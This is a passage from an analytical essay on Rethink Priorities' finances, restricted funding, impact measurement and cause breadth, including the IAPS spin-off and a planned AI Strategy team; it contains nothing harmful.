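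Leaders can reasonably want warning when jobs are at stake. But a funder may then hear a researcher's doubts only alongside a response from people who depend on its grant. Davis's skepticism about confident rankings of causes is a reason to let funders hear such doubts, since leaders may have no better evidence than the researcher who disagrees with them.

### The strains of 2025

In its review of 2025, Rethink Priorities reported that some projects had taken longer than expected because it lacked capacity. Davis was in his first full year as sole CEO, Carolyn Footitt became the permanent chief operating officer, and a few staff took extended leave. Changing US compliance rules and preparing to separate IAPS created more work for the operations team.

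Most of these problems could have arisen at any organization of RP's size, but one in the animal welfare department was more closely tied to RP's choice of subjects. The department was short of staff and had trouble finding contractors for its more specialized topics, which slowed several projects. In response, it planned to hire someone to coordinate its work on farmed insects, shrimp and wild animals, and to put more effort into training new researchers. Davis's practice of bringing in outside experts works only where they exist, and the neglected fields he prefers tend to have very few.

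## What does breadth cost, and when does a specialist organization do better?

The neglected fields that Davis prefers are short of donors as well as researchers. In 2022 he told 80,000 Hours that work on invertebrates was particularly hard to raise money for.

Foundational research starts from a general sense that a question is important. Nobody has asked for an answer, and the researchers have no particular decision in mind. The founders worked this way in 2018, but by 2022 RP did little foundational research. Think-tank research also has no client, but RP has talked to the people it wants to influence and has an explicit idea of how the results could change what they do. The moral weight project started as think-tank research. Commissioned research answers a client's question within the client's own framework.

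Clients pay for commissioned work. For the other two kinds, RP needs either a donor who already cares about the question or unrestricted money, which it has little of.

### Where the money goes

RP expected to spend $5.75 million in 2025 on its research departments and core operations. This excludes IAPS, the fundraisers, the Interdisciplinary Research Team and Special Projects. In the table, "months covered" is how long the money in hand would last at the 2025 spending rate.

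| Area | 2025 spending | In hand, 30 Sept. 2025 | Months covered | Could use by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $1,035,000 | $1,265,000 | 15 | $1,785,000 |
| Animal welfare | $1,595,000 | $1,405,000 | 11 | $2,185,000 |
| Worldview Investigations | $825,000 | $445,000 | 6 | $2,000,000 |
| Surveys | $355,000 | $220,000 | 7 | $305,000 |
| AI Strategy (not yet launched) | $25,000 | $15,000 | – | $525,000 |
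| Core operations | $1,915,000 | $1,590,000 | 10 | $2,500,000 |
| Total | $5,750,000 | $4,940,000 | 10 | $9,300,000 |

RP's leaders set a 2026 budget of $7.5 million without growth and thought they could productively use at least $9.3 million. Most of RP's income is restricted, meaning tied by the donor to a project or cause. Its main institutional funders rarely give unrestricted money. This is understandable, since a client wants a particular report and a foundation's animal welfare staff have an animal welfare budget to spend.

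Grant restrictions hurt a broad organization more than a narrow one. A malaria charity can spend a malaria grant on whatever it considers most useful, but RP can't spend that grant on shrimp, even if its researchers conclude that shrimp should come first.

RP aims to hold enough money to cover a year's spending in every area. In September 2025, global health had more than that, while Worldview Investigations had about six months' worth, the least of any established department. Worldview Investigations compares causes, so its work makes the most use of RP's breadth. RP said few funders support such comparisons, and it was looking for $825,000 to expand them.

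### What the restrictions do to the agenda

The global health team has wanted more freedom to do independent research for years. In 2022 Davis thought it could use at least $200,000 to $300,000 a year for projects closer to think-tank work than to consultancy. In 2025 commissions still took up nearly all its time. An independent project usually lasts about four weeks and costs $30,000 to $60,000. The team plans to raise the share of independent research from 5–10 percent to 20 percent. On its budget of about $1.035 million, that would take roughly $100,000 to $155,000 more, enough for two to five extra projects a year.

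Some of these projects are urgent. When the US government paused foreign aid in January 2025, the team had to find funding to write a guide for donors on how to respond. Others concern problems that may be much larger than people realize. The team has projected that deaths and disability from fungal diseases could double or triple by 2040. The usual estimate of the current toll is more than 1.7 million deaths a year, but it relies on a few studies, and the experts the team consulted think it is probably too low. RP wanted $50,000 to continue this work.

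The team's freedom to choose its own questions depends partly on Open Philanthropy, one of its regular clients, which has offered to match unrestricted gifts to the team, up to $400,000, through 2027. By late 2025 the team had raised about $100,000 toward the match and had pledges for another $150,000.

RP expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate work through the end of 2026, all from gifts and grants made for that purpose. It planned to spend no unrestricted money on work specific to invertebrates because the unrestricted pool was very small, RP had to maintain its reserves, and several of the pool's main contributors had other preferences. Donors' preferences therefore influenced even unrestricted spending. Flexible funding had helped start the moral weight project, but in 2026 a new idea about insects would have needed its own donor from the beginning.

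One prospective donor welcomed the policy because, if RP spent no unrestricted money on invertebrates, a gift for invertebrates couldn't free up such money for something else.

Clients also affect what outsiders can read. Davis said in *Q&A with Marcus Davis* that basically everything RP did was public by default. Two years later RP had finished perhaps a dozen global health reports, many of them for Open Philanthropy, and had published about three. RP had to rewrite the others for a general audience before publishing them, and some commissioned work involved private details. In 2025 many reports still went through editing and approval with clients and came out months after RP finished them.

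Davis accepts this drawback. He argued that a good answer is obviously valuable to a client about to spend millions, and that often nobody else will supply it. He is probably right about any single report. But outsiders also can't find mistakes in a secret report or reuse its results, and Davis himself defends explicit models on the grounds that critics can inspect them.

### How far do funders shape the choice of causes?

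In 2020 Davis said he would put doing important work ahead of getting funding if he had to choose, and did not want to take on much less valuable projects just because someone would fund them. At the time, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within the movement, provided a large share of RP's income. He was trying to find more donors, and Open Philanthropy had a policy of not providing more than half of an organization's funding.

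Davis later gave figures that help test his claim. Open Philanthropy gave RP $315,000 in 2021 for its work on moral weight, and $15,000 in 2023 to make a book on the subject free to read. Davis wrote that RP spent about another $603,000 on moral weight over the same period, using individual gifts and unrestricted money. In 2023 the Worldview Investigations team was on course to spend about $900,000, and Open Philanthropy provided $210,000 of it. Of that $210,000, $152,000 paid for research on the foundation's internal priorities. The remaining $58,000 covered less than a tenth of the cost of the team's public work.

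These figures support Davis's claim that RP pursued the work on its own initiative. He also denied that funders influenced RP's conclusions about causes. But funders can still affect what RP studies. When a reader asked whether RP planned to reduce the uncertainty in its comparisons between species, RP had nothing scheduled. It said that dedicated funding would make such a project more likely and that scoping it would cost about $2,000, which the reader offered to give himself.

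Paying attention to money can also be good strategy. Davis defended RP's global health work partly by saying that researchers could plausibly influence hundreds of millions of dollars more there than in animal welfare. He thought GiveWell alone was probably larger than all non-governmental spending on farmed animals. A small improvement to a very large budget can do more good than a big improvement to a small one. But an outsider can't easily tell whether RP follows money to redirect it or to pay salaries, because RP would work for the same clients in either case.

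### Measuring the results

Good evidence of impact would help show whether these compromises are worthwhile. In 2019 RP polled about 100 people whom its leaders considered particularly relevant. Many had read a significant amount of RP's work, but the poll found few clear cases of someone changing careers, or starting or dropping a charity or an intervention. Davis pointed out that many of these people were grantmakers or senior staff, who were less likely to change careers. This explains the result for careers better than the one for interventions, because grantmakers decide which interventions get money.

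Davis expected the impact of RP's research to vary a lot, with an occasional massive success. A poll of 100 people could easily miss one. By 2022 he had more examples of impact, although some were hard to check. He estimated that Neil Dullaghan's research on farmed animal strategy in the European Union had been worth a million or two dollars in additional giving opportunities, but he couldn't name the donors. RP's early research on invertebrates did not immediately change anyone's grants. Davis thought grantmakers began to take the subject more seriously over several years, which makes it hard to tell how much credit RP deserves.

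Influence can also do harm if the research is wrong. The reader who asked about comparisons between species understood that several funders and charity evaluators sometimes use RP's moral weights to check their conclusions. One estimate from the project puts a shrimp's welfare range, the span between its worst and best possible experiences, at 8 percent of a human's. The reader thought the ratio of the two species' neuron counts, one in a million, was also a reasonable guess, and it is 80,000 times smaller. If the smaller number is closer to the truth, RP's influence may have directed money to shrimp when it would have done more good elsewhere.

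Breadth makes the measurement even harder. A malaria charity can estimate how many deaths it has prevented. To add up its own results, RP would have to compare a better education grant with a better rule for insect farms, using the same disputed moral weights. RP was developing an evaluation system and planned to present results in 2026. The system was intended partly to show where the next dollar given to RP would do the most good, which requires the kind of ranking Davis distrusts.

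### From nuclear risk to an AI institute

RP's AI work shows what a broad organization can start and why a specialist might leave it. The founders started with nuclear risk, but by August 2022 RP had an AI governance team, another team for its other longtermist research, and a Special Projects group to help launch new longtermist projects.

The AI governance team grew into IAPS. Its mission is to reduce the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI, according to IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Its staff do long research projects and quick briefings on whatever decision-makers need at the time, and keep some of this work private. Commissioned work put RP under similar pressures, so specialization does not remove the conflict between being useful quickly and publishing everything.

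Specialization did make IAPS easier to fund. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3,011,895 (updated in July 2024) for IAPS's salaries and other operating costs. That is more than half of what RP expected to spend on all its departments and core operations in 2025, although the grant may cover more than one year. The grant was part of the foundation's focus on AI risk, the only cause IAPS works on, so IAPS could use it for most of what it does. A grant to RP for one cause doesn't help its other departments.

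Davis said both organizations thought they could achieve more apart after the separation planned for 2026. He said there were a variety of reasons, but specified only that they needed different operational support. This is a drawback of breadth, because one operations team had to serve both a policy institute and research departments.

The separation was still incomplete in mid-2026. In April, IAPS relied on RP's operations department and was accountable to RP's board. In June, it described itself as a project under RP's fiscal sponsorship.

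### Starting again on AI

A reader asked why RP wanted a new AI team just as the old one was leaving. Davis replied that plenty of AI work falls outside the Washington policy research that IAPS mainly does. He thought RP might have an advantage in helping new groups start and in exploring new research questions.

Rethink Priorities (RP) wanted $270,000 in base funding for the AI Strategy team, or $525,000 to operate at full scale through its first year. It advertised for a team lead at $120,000 to $200,000 a year, with applications closing on 8 February 2026. At the top of that range, the lead's salary would use almost three-quarters of the base funding, leaving little for the analysts the lead was supposed to manage. Judging by RP's April staff list, the team had probably not started by then.

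The AI projects that RP sponsors were further along. Besides Apollo Research and Truthful AI, they include the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which promotes research on AI and law, and the Centre for AI Security and Access, which aims to make advanced AI widely available without weakening safeguards. Special Projects recruited Vista's director of program strategy and helped with logistics for Vista's first academic workshop. Special Projects planned to take on more projects in 2026, mainly on AI risk.

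Research on digital minds makes more use of RP's breadth. For 2026, Worldview Investigations planned an AI Cognition Initiative and sought $130,000 to study how society should respond if AI systems become conscious. The options include individual rights like those of humans, welfare protections like those of animals, and an entirely new legal framework. RP's researchers had faced a similar problem when they had to judge whether invertebrates, which are very unlike humans, might be conscious. An AI policy institute would have had little reason to employ people with that experience.

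The animal welfare team has also started to examine how AI could affect fish farming, and it wanted $30,000 to study whether AI will make meat alternatives cheaper. A specialist group could do either project, but an AI group might not think to study fish, and an animal group might struggle to judge forecasts about AI.

### When concentrating on one cause works better

Choosing well within a cause can matter as much as choosing the cause. Davis told Clearer Thinking that charities can differ in effectiveness by a factor of 10 or 100, even when they address the same problem and all of them work. Finding the best ones takes years of familiarity with one field's evidence. A donor who chooses a cause by rough judgment and then finds its best charity may do more good than one who compares causes carefully and funds an average charity. Davis said his easiest advice to someone with $1,000 is to give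 it to GiveWell, which looks for the best charities in global health.

Concentrating on one cause is also attractive when time seems short. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years may see every researcher hired for another cause as a missed opportunity. They would want an organization whose leaders, donors and staff all treat AI as urgent, and whose leaders don't spend time on budgets for shrimp research. Wildeford's move from co-CEO to AI work in 2024 may partly reflect this reasoning.

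Davis's best reply is that a confident bet on one cause may do nothing or even backfire. He noted that when RP compared projects under several approaches to risk, the Against Malaria Foundation looked good under most of them, while none of the projects to reduce existential risk did. That is a good reason for a donor to keep supporting malaria nets. It is a weaker reason for one organization to study both nets and AI, since GiveWell could study nets and IAPS could study AI.

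A stronger argument for breadth is that specialist organizations find it hard to leave their cause. Davis observed that GiveWell isn't going to move its money to animal welfare, whatever anyone discovers about chickens. RP's researchers and grants don't move easily between causes either, but its leaders can open a new department without giving up the organization's purpose. This allowed RP, which began with vaccines and invertebrates, to build an AI policy team within four years.

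A specialist is therefore likely to do better once a field has enough work for full careers and a funder willing to support a whole organization. AI policy had reached that point by 2024. RP began researching digital minds with flexible funding, before many others were working on the subject. If governments start to legislate on digital minds and large funders take an interest, RP's researchers in that area may have the same reasons to leave that IAPS had.
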